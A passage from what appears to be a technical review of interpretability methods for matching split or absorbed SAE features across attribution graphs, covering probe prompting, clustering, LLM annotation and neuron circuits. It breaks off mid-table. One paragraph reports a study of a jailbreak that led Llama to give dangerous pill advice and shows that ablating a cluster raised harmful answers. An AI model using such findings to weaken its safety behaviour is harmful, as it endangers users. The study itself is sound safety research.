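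In the spelling example of absorption, one dictionary has clean features for "starts with S", active on 25% of inputs, and "short", active on 5%. The other has the absorbing versions. With co-activation similarity and a very small $\varepsilon$, the plan sends 80% of the clean "starts with S" feature's weight to its absorbing counterpart and 20% to the absorbing "short" feature, which is exactly the share of the parent's energy that the child has absorbed. The absorbing "short" feature receives half its weight from each clean feature, which accurately reflects what it writes.

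These results hold when no other features compete for the weight, and they depend on the similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which switching to causal similarity makes the plan move weight from the specific feature to what remains of the general one.

Their experiments compare SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points. In two SAEs for a small story-writing model, for example, two features responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On text about families, 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the weight the second received. This would be consistent with the first feature covering only part of what the second covers. The proportions also depended on the text. They differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests, so families formed on general text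 may fit a specialised set of prompts poorly. Low-energy features matched especially poorly in larger dictionaries. A group of them with 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the total cost. This is a concern for splitting, because a fragment of a concept has less energy than the whole.

These comparisons use two dictionaries on the same text, so applying the plan to different prompts in one dictionary is an extrapolation. One way to do it would be to use a smaller dictionary for the same layer as a reference. Features of the larger dictionary that receive weight from the same small-dictionary feature would form a family. The four "country" fragments could then be grouped even by co-activation, because each fires alongside the smaller dictionary's unsplit feature. But the smaller dictionary needs to represent the concept with one feature, and its features may be blends, since small dictionaries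 are prone to hedging.

We could also compute a transport plan directly between the features of two graphs. Co-activation would not work as the similarity measure, because two fragments of a split feature would look as different as two unrelated features. The plan also has to send all the weight somewhere, so it might well send the Texas features in the Dallas graph to the California features in the Oakland graph. This would look like a match unless the researcher also checked the transport cost.

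### Families built around an active parent

The idea of feature families comes from work on searching scientific literature. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings (single vectors that summarise a text) of more than 420,000 abstracts in astronomy and machine learning. They built families from co-activation in four steps:

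1. For each pair of features, calculate the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires, and drop links below 0.1.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect the features without forming loops.
3. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, so that a family consists of a parent and everything below it.
4. Remove the parents and repeat, which reveals smaller families that may overlap with the earlier ones.

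The typical family had five to seven features. In astronomy, parents and children fired together about 7 to 12 times as much as children did with each other, but in machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family whose description reliably predicted when its members would fire.

The children in such a family resemble fragments because they mostly fire on different inputs, but each fires with the parent, and this connects them. If a concept has split completely, there is no parent to connect its fragments, and if a child has fully absorbed its parent's content, the two never fire together. Co-activation families should therefore work best in dictionaries where the parent stays active, such as those trained as hierarchies. But matching by identity already works well when the parent is active, so families add the least in these dictionaries.

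*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* linked each feature in SAEs of Gemma-2-2B to the narrowest other feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. When that broader feature fired on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of the links were between a category and a member, such as "news media" and "Reuters". However, for 87% of the linked features, the broader feature fired more often than that. A hierarchy also appeared in artificial data that had none, because of how the concepts were arranged in space. A family found from co-activation alone may therefore have no shared meaning.

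### Meta-SAEs and overlapping families

A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the output directions of another SAE. It represents each direction as a sum of a few simpler directions, called meta-latents. Features whose directions share a meta-latent are candidates for the same family, even if they never fire together.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 output directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE. Each direction used about four meta-latents on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test the descriptions, the researchers gave a language model the meta-latents of one feature and asked it to choose that feature's description from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE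 explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it leaves out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Some meta-latents are also puzzling, such as the one for Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system.

The Einstein feature belongs to several families at once, which a simple partition can't represent. Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes to explain why such features arise. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one feature for the same square. The nine can be grouped into three families by colour or three by shape. A researcher studying how a model handles colour needs the colour grouping, but nothing in the dictionary makes it more correct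 than the other.

This is part of their evidence that SAEs don't find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by *stitching*, or moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, it represents something the smaller SAE lacks. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already covers the same content, and they swap the feature for its equivalents instead. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. One was a feature for "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.3.

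The lack of canonical units weakens the case for a single, all-purpose set of families, but it doesn't rule out a set chosen for a particular question. However, if a researcher chooses the grouping after seeing which one makes the graphs agree, the agreement is no longer evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Linking an absorbing feature to its parent

Absorption needs separate treatment because the child feature carries its parent's content but also has a meaning of its own. If we merged "short" with "starts with S", any edge from "short" to a later feature for "tall" would become an edge from "starts with S" to "tall", connecting a letter to a word about height.

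Any threshold on direction similarity low enough to join the "country" fragments also joins "short" to "starts with S". The absorbing "short" feature writes $u + v$, so its similarity to the parent direction $u$ is 0.71. Two "country" fragments that each combine the shared country direction with an equally strong direction for their own continent have a similarity of only 0.5.

Instead, we can divide the child's edges. If a later feature reads the direction $q$, the "short" feature's effect on it, per unit of activation, is

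$$\langle u + v, q \rangle = \langle u, q \rangle + \langle v, q \rangle$$

The $\langle u, q \rangle$ part goes to the "starts with S" family and the rest stays with "short". The whole edge to "say S" goes to the family, so the "short" and "snake" graphs match, while the edge to "tall" stays with "short". This repairs only the outgoing edges, so any incoming edge that the absorption removed is still missing.

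This method requires knowing which features have absorbed which parents. A meta-SAE might suggest candidates, such as the capital-E part of the Einstein feature. However, that part would indicate absorption only if a general feature for words starting with E did not activate on "Einstein".

The blog post *Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025), by Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues, describes a more direct search for pairs of SAE features that affect similar features in a later SAE but never fire on the same token. Suppose the later SAE has clean features for "starts with S" and "short", but in the earlier SAE the "short" feature has absorbed "starts with S". Removing the earlier "short" feature affects both later features, while removing the earlier "starts with S" feature affects only the later "starts with S" feature. The researchers list each earlier feature's effects on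 all the later features and compare the lists by cosine similarity. This comparison doesn't require the two earlier features to fire together, unlike the causal similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, which is zero when they don't.

The search did not work well on Gemma-2-2B. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated. Others never fired together on about a million prompts but did on prompts the researchers made up. The search can also pick out features for single words, such as "Barack" and "Obama", which have similar effects but can't both fire on one token. The scores did not fall into two clear groups, and the researchers found apparent absorption at both ends of the range.

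In theory, there is also a problem if the later SAE has absorbed the same content in the same way. Removing the earlier "short" feature then affects only the later "short" feature, so the two absorbing features appear to have nothing in common. This could happen often in an attribution graph, which uses transcoders trained in the same way at every layer.

The links may also be numerous and irregular. In the Gemma-2-2B SAEs studied in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the words its parent missed, although together they accounted for 50–71%. Almost none of them (0.01%) were proper special cases of the parent, and about half the tokens they fired on did not start with the parent's letter. In one SAE, the "S" feature missed 682 tokens, 306 of which were absorbed by a feature for "st" that also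 fires on "estanding". A link from that feature to "starts with S" should apply only to tokens that start with S. When Chanin and colleagues identified the feature that had absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short", they had a trained probe and a list of words to check against. For a concept such as "country" or "capital", a researcher would first have to build both.

### How a threshold causes false merges

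Direction similarity has no standard threshold. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs, after checking which features lowered the error when stitched in. They chose these values to compare features between dictionaries of different sizes, and there is little reason to expect the same values to work for grouping features into families within one dictionary.

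There may not be natural gaps between families that make it easy to choose where to divide them. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) maps SAE features from an image-recognition model by cosine similarity. The map has clear structure within some families, such as curve detectors, but the boundaries between families are much less distinct.

Linking every pair above a threshold can also produce chains that put dissimilar features in the same family. If features A and B have a similarity of 0.7, and so do B and C, then A and C can be at right angles. With a threshold of 0.4, A and C can have a similarity as low as −0.68. Requiring every pair in a family to pass the threshold prevents this, but it may leave out real fragments that are less similar to each other.

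Even very similar directions can have opposite effects. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example with two features that write $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, scaled to length 1. Their similarity is 0.98. But if the later layers respond only to $v$, one feature pushes the output up and the other pushes it down. If the two were joined, their edges would cancel whenever both were active. Comparing the features' effects when active would reveal the difference, because that measure would be −1.

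Most false merges probably involve related concepts rather than such extreme cases. "Texas" and "California" features might both write a shared "US state" direction plus a part of their own. If the shared and separate parts were equally strong, the features' similarity would be 0.5, the same as for the "country" fragments. Joining them is useful for studying whether the model works out a state before naming its capital, but it removes the explanation for why the model answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Similarity can't determine whether to join them, because the two cases look identical in the dictionary.

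False merges also make graphs look more alike. In Birardi and Paulo's comparison of the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 55 features appeared only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. If we paired each of the 55 with a different one of the 62, however unrelated, the Jaccard overlap would rise from 0.56 to 0.97. A rise in overlap after grouping therefore means little without controls such as unrelated prompts and random groups of the same size, which a test of hierarchical dictionaries would also need.

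## The case for grouping features by their role in the circuit

To decide whether "Texas" and "California" features should count as one node, we can look at what they do in the computation under study, since we can't decide this from similarity of direction or co-activation. On this view, two features are the same node if they do the same job, even if they have different output directions and never fire together. In the twelve questions about capitals, every "country" fragment fires on the name of a country and drives "say a capital", so all four fragments would be one node.

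This definition is partly circular. To see that two fragments both drive "say a capital", we first have to recognise "say a capital" in both graphs, and the dictionary may have split that concept too. Researchers have mostly avoided this by describing features in terms of words, so that two features have the same role if they fire on the same kinds of words or make the same words more likely, regardless of which other features they connect to.

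### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group the features of an attribution graph by how they respond to a few related sentences. Their pipeline, *probe prompting*, has five steps:

1. Keep the most influential features, by default enough to cover 95% of the total influence. This typically leaves 200–700 features.
2. Have a language model write four or five *probes*, short sentences about the concepts in the original prompt. For a question about Wilmington, the probes include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover".
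3. Run the features on the probes and summarise each feature's responses, including which word it peaks on, how consistent that word is, and how often the peak falls on a function word such as "is" or "the".
4. Use fixed rules to give each feature one of four roles.
5. Name each feature after a word in the probes, and merge features that have the same role and name into a supernode.

| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Example |
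|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one particular word | Fires on "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related words | Fires on "Hopper", "painter" and "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | Fires on most words in sentences about state capitals |
| Say X | Peaks on function words before a particular word | Fires on "by" and "is" before the name of a founder |

For example, feature 74108 in layer 20 fires most strongly on "is" and "the" in the probes, with its highest activation just before the word "capital". Because it is a late-layer feature that peaks on function words, the pipeline gives it the "say X" role. To find X, the pipeline looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the peak, searching forwards from words like "is" and backwards from "of". Here it finds "capital", so it names the feature "Say capital". The pipeline groups all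 features with the same role and name into one supernode, even if their output directions differ.

If a dictionary had split "say capital" by phrasing, the fragments in different graphs would probably all be named "say capital", so a researcher could match them by name. Fragments of "country" would be harder to match because the pipeline names a concept feature after the word on which it activates most strongly. A European fragment might be named "France" and an African one "Kenya". To treat them as one node, a researcher would have to decide that both features play the same role in the circuit.

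An earlier version of the work, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025), compares these groups with groups based on cosine similarity. In a graph for the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the activation patterns of features in the same group had an average similarity of 0.76 with probe prompting and 0.13 with cosine grouping. But probe prompting forms its groups from the features' responses to the probes, so its groups should do well on a measure of how similar those responses are. The comparison also covers only 39 features from one graph.

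### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo provide stronger evidence by intervening on the groups. On the Dallas prompt, for example, they suppress the features in the Dallas graph's supernodes and amplify the features in the Oakland graph's supernodes. They count the swap as a success if the model then names Sacramento within about ten tokens. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports 45,596 interventions in all on Gemma-2-2B.

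Each swap involves up to three sets of supernodes. For US states, these represent the city in the prompt, the state that contains it and the state's capital. By default, Birardi and Paulo swap all three sets and amplify the new features by a factor of 20. They also try each set alone and each pair of sets, for seven combinations in total, and search for a better strength when the default fails. The table gives the success rates.

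| Domain | Pairs | Middle step only | All three sets (default) | Best variant for each pair | Matched random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 24.1% | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 9.1% | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

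The 72.8% for US states is the share of pairs for which at least one variant worked. A researcher who wanted to change the model's answer on a new pair wouldn't know in advance which variant to use. Always swapping only the state and capital sets worked for 43.6% of pairs. Swapping the city features as well lowered this to the default rate, probably because they represent the input rather than the answer.

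Birardi and Paulo used a random control, which is a layer-matched set of features from outside the concept groups, and an influence-matched control, which takes the most influential features in each graph until their total influence equals that of the named groups. Both controls had low success rates, which suggests that the groups contain specific information about the new entity, and that their effect doesn't come simply from changing many features or especially influential ones.

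The controls had fewer chances to succeed than the named groups, which had seven combinations for each pair, compared with three random sets and one influence-matched set. Birardi and Paulo also give two different success rates for a random set at the default strength on US states, 0.2% and 4.6%. The higher rate contradicts the 0.7% in the table, because the best of three sets can't do worse than the average set. Even if the higher rate is correct, at least one of seven random sets would succeed on at most 32% of the pairs, still far below 72.8%.

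Suppressing features without amplifying others is a much weaker test. On US states, the default swap removed the model's original answer 92.8% of the time, but random features removed it 83.4% of the time. So if an answer disappears when a researcher suppresses a group, that is only weak evidence that the group represents the concept in its name.

Swaps of the middle step alone are the most informative for matching nodes. Amplifying a "say Sacramento" feature pushes directly towards the answer, so it can work without the rest of the circuit. Replacing only the state features tests whether the later steps can use "California" in place of "Texas". This worked for 24.1% of the US pairs, and replacing only the book features worked for 63.3% of the pairs about books. In those cases, the different features seem to play the same role in the computation.

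The results for paintings are much weaker. In the 56 pairs for which Birardi and Paulo ran the influence-matched control, the named groups succeeded on 16.1% and the control on 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers in this domain are painters' first names, such as "Claude", which have many other associations. The graphs also had the highest share of error nodes, 17%, so the groups may be missing part of the mechanism.

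### Comparison with supernodes made by hand

Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with the hand-annotated Dallas graph. They started from prompts about each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups. When they shuffled the names of the human supernodes, none of the swaps worked.

The human groups were much smaller, with an average of four amplified features per attempt compared with about 96 for the automatic groups. They also typically worked at a lower strength. This suggests that many features in the automatic groups contribute little to the swap, and that similar success rates don't mean the two methods found the same nodes. The comparison covers only one target graph. It also tests the human groups only as a source of features to amplify, because the features to suppress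 always came from the automatic groups.

Names were useful mainly for identifying which features to leave out. An earlier version of this experiment used names from probe prompting to try different subsets of features. The 200 most influential Dallas features succeeded for 82% of the states, but the success rate fell to 2% when Birardi and Paulo amplified all 200 together.

### The same feature in two graphs

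For matching by role to replace matching by feature identity, a feature should usually have the same role in related graphs. Birardi and Paulo checked this for features that appear in the graphs of two entities from the same domain. They counted how often these features were in the same supernode in both graphs, in a supernode renamed for the new entity (such as "say Sacramento" instead of "say Austin"), or in an unrelated one.

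| Domain | Same supernode | Renamed for the new entity | Unrelated supernode |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Paintings | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| Products | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Books | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |

Matching by exact name would miss between 23% and 53% of the matches found by feature identity. Treating "say Austin" and "say Sacramento" as the same role would easily fix some of these misses. Unrelated names are a bigger problem, especially for books, although Birardi and Paulo suspect that their keyword matching handles literary names badly.

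Renaming may hide parent features, not just general features for naming a capital. Four of the features shared by the Dallas and Oakland graphs are in the "Texas" supernode in the first graph and the "California" supernode in the second. Each may well be a parent feature for US states, but in both graphs it is labeled as a child feature for a single state.

These figures show only how consistently the pipeline names the same feature. Birardi and Paulo don't measure how often it gives different fragments of one concept the same name, which is what we need to know for splitting. A test could take a concept known to be split, such as words that start with L, which have separate uppercase and lowercase features, and check whether the pipeline groups those features when each appears in a different graph.

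### Clustering over a whole dataset

Probe prompting starts from one graph at a time. *ADAG* instead forms its groups from all the prompts in a dataset, so every prompt has the same set of nodes. It groups individual MLP neurons, mainly in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the method could also group dictionary features.

For each neuron on each prompt, the method calculates an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists of numbers. One measures how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. If the neuron has activation $m$, the input tokens have vectors $x_i$ and the candidate outputs have scores $y_j$, then

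$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

To compare two neurons on one prompt, the method takes the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $c$, and sets negative values to zero. It combines them as

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

which is high only if both are high. If $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. This matters because neurons that respond to the same words often have opposite effects on the answer. With this formula and 64 clusters, almost no two neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects on the output. The share was 10–23% for standard clustering methods.

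The method then averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear, and sets their similarity to zero if there are none. This is a serious limitation for matching split features, because two "country" fragments that fire on different continents would have a similarity of zero even if they did the same job. The clustering could still join them through other features that resemble both, but without direct evidence that they match. Pruning can cause the same problem by removing one of two similar units from each graph.

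On questions about US state capitals, many clusters are specific to one state, with labels such as "Georgia Savannah" and "Alaska Anchorage". Others apply much more widely. The table shows what happened on three prompts when the researchers set one cluster's neurons to zero.

| Correct answer | "Capital city first token" cluster removed | Cluster for the relevant state removed |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | "Texas" becomes the top answer (93.4%) | "Austin" falls to 52.7% |
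| Sacramento | "California" becomes the top answer (87.1%) | "Sacramento" is at 89.1% |
| Atlanta | "Georgia" is the top answer (96.5%) | "Atlanta" falls to 5.5% |

The "capital city first token" cluster is a good candidate for an input-general node. Without it, the model names the state instead of its capital on all three prompts. The evidence is a little weaker for Atlanta, because the model seems to rank "Georgia" above "Atlanta" on that prompt anyway. Removing most other clusters leaves "Georgia" at roughly 60–70% and "Atlanta" at about a third.

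The state clusters have less consistent effects. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster greatly lowers the probability of "Austin", which is normally 96.5%. Removing "Los Angeles California" leaves the probability of "Sacramento" only a few percentage points lower than removing most other clusters does. The two clusters look like counterparts, but the model may rely on them to different degrees, or the clustering may have put some of the important California neurons in other clusters.

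The researchers did not directly compare these clusters with human ones. They gave a language model and a human expert the same eight hand-made supernodes for the Dallas prompt and asked each to describe them. Another language model then used the descriptions to predict the attribution profiles. For inputs, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 with the language model's descriptions and 0.78 with the human's. For outputs, the figures were 0.81 and 0.65. The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 descriptions. The result shows that a language model can describe a good group, but the experiment did not test whether ADAG can find one.

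The human supernodes also keep "Dallas" and "Texas" apart, while the automatic clustering puts them in one cluster labeled "Dallas Texas". This is probably because attribution profiles trace everything back to the input tokens. A "Texas" neuron fires because the prompt contains "Dallas", so its input list resembles that of a "Dallas" neuron, and both make answers related to Texas more likely. The cluster is useful for changing the answer, but it may hide the step from city to state that researchers wanted the graph to show.

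Shared clusters make it possible to follow one node through many prompts. The researchers used this to study a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) that led Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt and found that the more influence one cluster had on a variant, the less often that variant produced harmful advice (a correlation of −0.70). Setting the cluster to zero on the original prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though it also made more of the answers incoherent.

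### Having a language model group the features

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from the words it promotes or suppresses and five passages that activate it. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, and adds the remaining features in batches. A final pass merges equivalent groups and removes irrelevant ones. This costs about five cents for a small graph, so a researcher could afford to process hundreds of prompts.

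On 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given place, the pipeline found a group for the state or country 97 times. It missed a relevant feature in two of the other three graphs, and the third had no such feature. Amplifying the state or country groups generally made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely. A researcher comparing prompts can therefore see that nearly all the graphs contain the middle step, even if they represent it with different features.

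Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of a similar size. When it had to recognise passages that activate a group's features, the scores were almost equal, at about 82%. Different judging models gave similar results. But this test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, and the pipeline uses those descriptions to form its groups.

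The pipeline groups features mainly by meaning rather than by their place in the circuit, although it does distinguish "Texas" from "say Texas". It doesn't use a feature's layer, its token position, or the edges that show which features influence it and which it influences. Two "Texas" features that feed into different parts of a mechanism could therefore easily end up in the same group.

Its groups also depend on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, the instructions allow the model to merge neighbouring southern states into one group while keeping Texas separate. On a prompt about Atlanta, the same Texas feature might belong in the group with its neighbours. This makes each graph easier to read, but researchers can't assume that groups in different graphs have the same boundaries.

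A group of features can be coherent and still reveal little about a mechanism. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems, which language models are known to solve by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of its last digit. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet on a sample of these graphs, the judge picked out the correct group member 87% of the time. If two addition problems both have a "plus sign" group, we still know almost nothing about whether the model adds the numbers in the same way.

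### Joint effects and fragments

A successful swap shows that the features in a group can change the answer together, but it doesn't show that they are fragments of one concept. Suppose amplifying three features raises the score for "Sacramento" by 5, which is enough to make it the top answer. Their individual effects could be 5, 0 and 0, in which case two of the features are irrelevant. The effects could also be 2, 2 and 1, but the features might represent three different concepts, such as California, the west coast and state government, that each help to produce "Sacramento".

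Fragments should be able to replace one another. If two features are fragments of "country", turning off the one that is active and turning on the other should leave the "say a capital" feature about as active as before. The model's specific answer might change, because each fragment may also carry information about its own continent. Swapping whole groups doesn't test whether individual fragments are interchangeable, since all the members change together.

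Birardi and Paulo's results show that a group's effect can depend on many features. In swaps from six other products to Facebook, amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential features never worked, but amplifying the full group of 67 did. This could mean that the concept is spread over many fragments or that the answer needs several different kinds of information, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

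The strength of the intervention is another complication. At the default factor of 20, some swaps made the model produce fragments of computer code, and many swaps to Oklahoma failed, though they worked at a factor of 5. Features may also interact differently at such high activations than on ordinary text, so a successful swap is better evidence of what a group can do than of what it normally does.

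*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the contexts that activate a feature do not establish what the feature causes. Its effects can also vary between contexts. Probe prompting assigns roles mostly from activations, so it could give two features the same role even if they push the answer in opposite directions. To check, a researcher could change each feature separately on several prompts and compare the effects.

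### Names that merge unlike features

Matching features by name introduces errors that matching by feature identity avoids. Birardi and Paulo's pipeline uses only the first token of a name, so features for New York and New Mexico could both become "New" unless someone corrects the names. In their examples, a feature that mostly detects Rhode Island is named "Island", and a feature for Hawaii could plausibly get the same name.

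Words with several meanings cause similar problems. In a Dallas graph, Patel and colleagues found a feature for "capital" in the financial sense. On probes about state capitals, a feature like this might peak on the same word as a feature for capital cities, and probe prompting would then merge the two. Patel and colleagues reduce this risk by using descriptions based on a wider range of texts and telling their model to keep alternative meanings separate.

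A name can also be too broad for what a group represents. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, rather than Topeka, the capital. The "Kansas" group seems to have represented cities in Kansas more than the state as an intermediate step to its capital. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, a virtual-reality headset maker, the "company" group promoted "Rift", a headset, instead of the founder's name.

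Such errors would make different circuits look alike. If the "Kansas" group represents the state in one graph and the state's cities in another, matching by name would combine the two groups into a single node. The merged circuit would appear to have a general step from state to capital, even if only one of the groups can perform it.

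## The case for using neurons instead of learned features

Grouping tries to rejoin features that a dictionary has separated. Researchers could avoid the problem by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead. A given neuron is the same unit on every prompt, and dictionary training cannot split it or let a more specific unit absorb part of its role. Using neurons also requires no extra training. That may matter more now, because the Anthropic interpretability team that trained the CLTs behind the best-known attribution graphs has changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the past year the team has moved from complete accounts of mechanisms towards safety work that could help within 18 months.

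Neurons also give every researcher the same nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting values within each pair. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder. About half of those were near copies of single neurons.

The usual objection to neurons is that many respond to unrelated things. Earlier comparisons also suggested that neuron circuits had to be much larger than feature circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the difference in size came from where in the MLP earlier researchers looked and how they measured each unit's influence.

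### Activations and outputs

Most recent language models use gated MLPs. If $x$ is the MLP's input, the layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}x) \odot W_{up}x, \qquad o = W_{down}h$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $h$ are the neuron activations, and $o$ is the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies had used the entries of $o$ as their "neurons".

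Arora and colleagues use the activations $h$ instead of the outputs $o$. Each entry of $h$ has its own nonlinearity, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual entries. The same isn't true of $o$, because each of its entries mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single active neuron can write to all 4,096 entries of $o$, so a mechanism that needs one entry of $h$ might need thousands of entries of $o$. Switching from $o$ to $h$ made circuits about 100 times smaller.

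### A cheaper measure of influence

The second change concerns attribution. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the original one, and averages the gradient over those steps. Ten steps require ten backward passes through the model, and the result can be noisy.

Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP, which takes one backward pass. Like the local replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*, it freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. It also freezes the nonlinear part of SiLU. The score of neuron $v$ is then

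$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $y$ is the output the researchers want to explain.

After this freezing, each neuron's activation is still a product of two terms, and ordinary gradients count a product twice. If the terms are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each term by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, so that the scores add up to the output. RelP uses the freezing only to assign credit, and the researchers test circuits on the original model.

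### Circuit size and faithfulness

The main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". There were four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each template, Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their average score over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They measured

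$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}$$

Here $y(M)$ is the full model's average preference for the correct verb, $y(C)$ is the preference when every unit outside the circuit is held at its average activation, and $y(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every unit in the model is held at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. If the researchers instead hold the circuit's units at their averages and leave the other units alone, the score should be 0.

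In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both ideals, and circuits made of SAE features needed about as many units. With integrated gradients, neurons had still been somewhat behind SAE features. Activations also did better than outputs in the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to the SAEs.

Connections were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read.

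The comparison also used SAEs, whereas attribution graphs use transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, graphs built with Gemma Scope transcoders explained more of the influence on the output than neuron graphs did when each had 10 to 100 active units per token. Transcoders the researchers had trained with a different method did not have this advantage. So neuron graphs can be as small as graphs of learned features in some settings, but a good transcoder may still give a more complete graph for the same number of nodes.

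### Neurons that recur across prompts

The agreement test is evidence of a circuit that holds across prompts, since one fixed set of neurons worked on sentences that weren't used to choose it. But the new sentences followed the same templates, and the SAE circuits also passed the test, so it doesn't show that neurons are easier to match across prompts than features are.

Arora and colleagues found a clearer example when they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions about state capitals. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 was active on every prompt. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. No feature was as consistent in the "during" test, though that test used a different concept and a different model.

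Other tasks had no such neuron. The researchers asked a model for the opposites of six words in nine languages, and no single neuron represented "opposite" on all 54 prompts. But they found neurons for individual languages and for shared meanings such as temperature.

Each neuron's influence was tested on 10,000 addition problems to see how well it identified sums with a given last digit. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random problem whose sum ends in that digit ranks above a random problem whose sum doesn't. One neuron scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1. For sums ending in 6, eight neurons scored above 0.8. A model can therefore spread one concept over several neurons even when no dictionary is used.

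The low consistency figures in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggest that most neurons in a circuit may not recur across prompts. But those circuits contained a tenth of the model's neurons, far more than the 200 that were enough for subject–verb agreement. A small set of shared neurons could produce most of the behavior while the others in the circuit change from prompt to prompt. Pruning can still remove a neuron from one graph and leave it in another.

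### False matches and missed matches

Matching by identity misses a real match when a dictionary splits a concept, and it can produce a false match when we use neurons instead. Suppose one neuron responds to both countries and chemical elements, and we compare twelve questions about capitals with twelve questions about chemical symbols. Suppose also that a dictionary for the same model splits "country" into four features, each active on three of the capital questions, and has a single "element" feature.

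The 24 prompts form 276 pairs. The nodes should match in the 132 pairs where both questions are of the same kind, but not in the other 144.

| Node | Correct matches (of 132) | Missed matches | False matches (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
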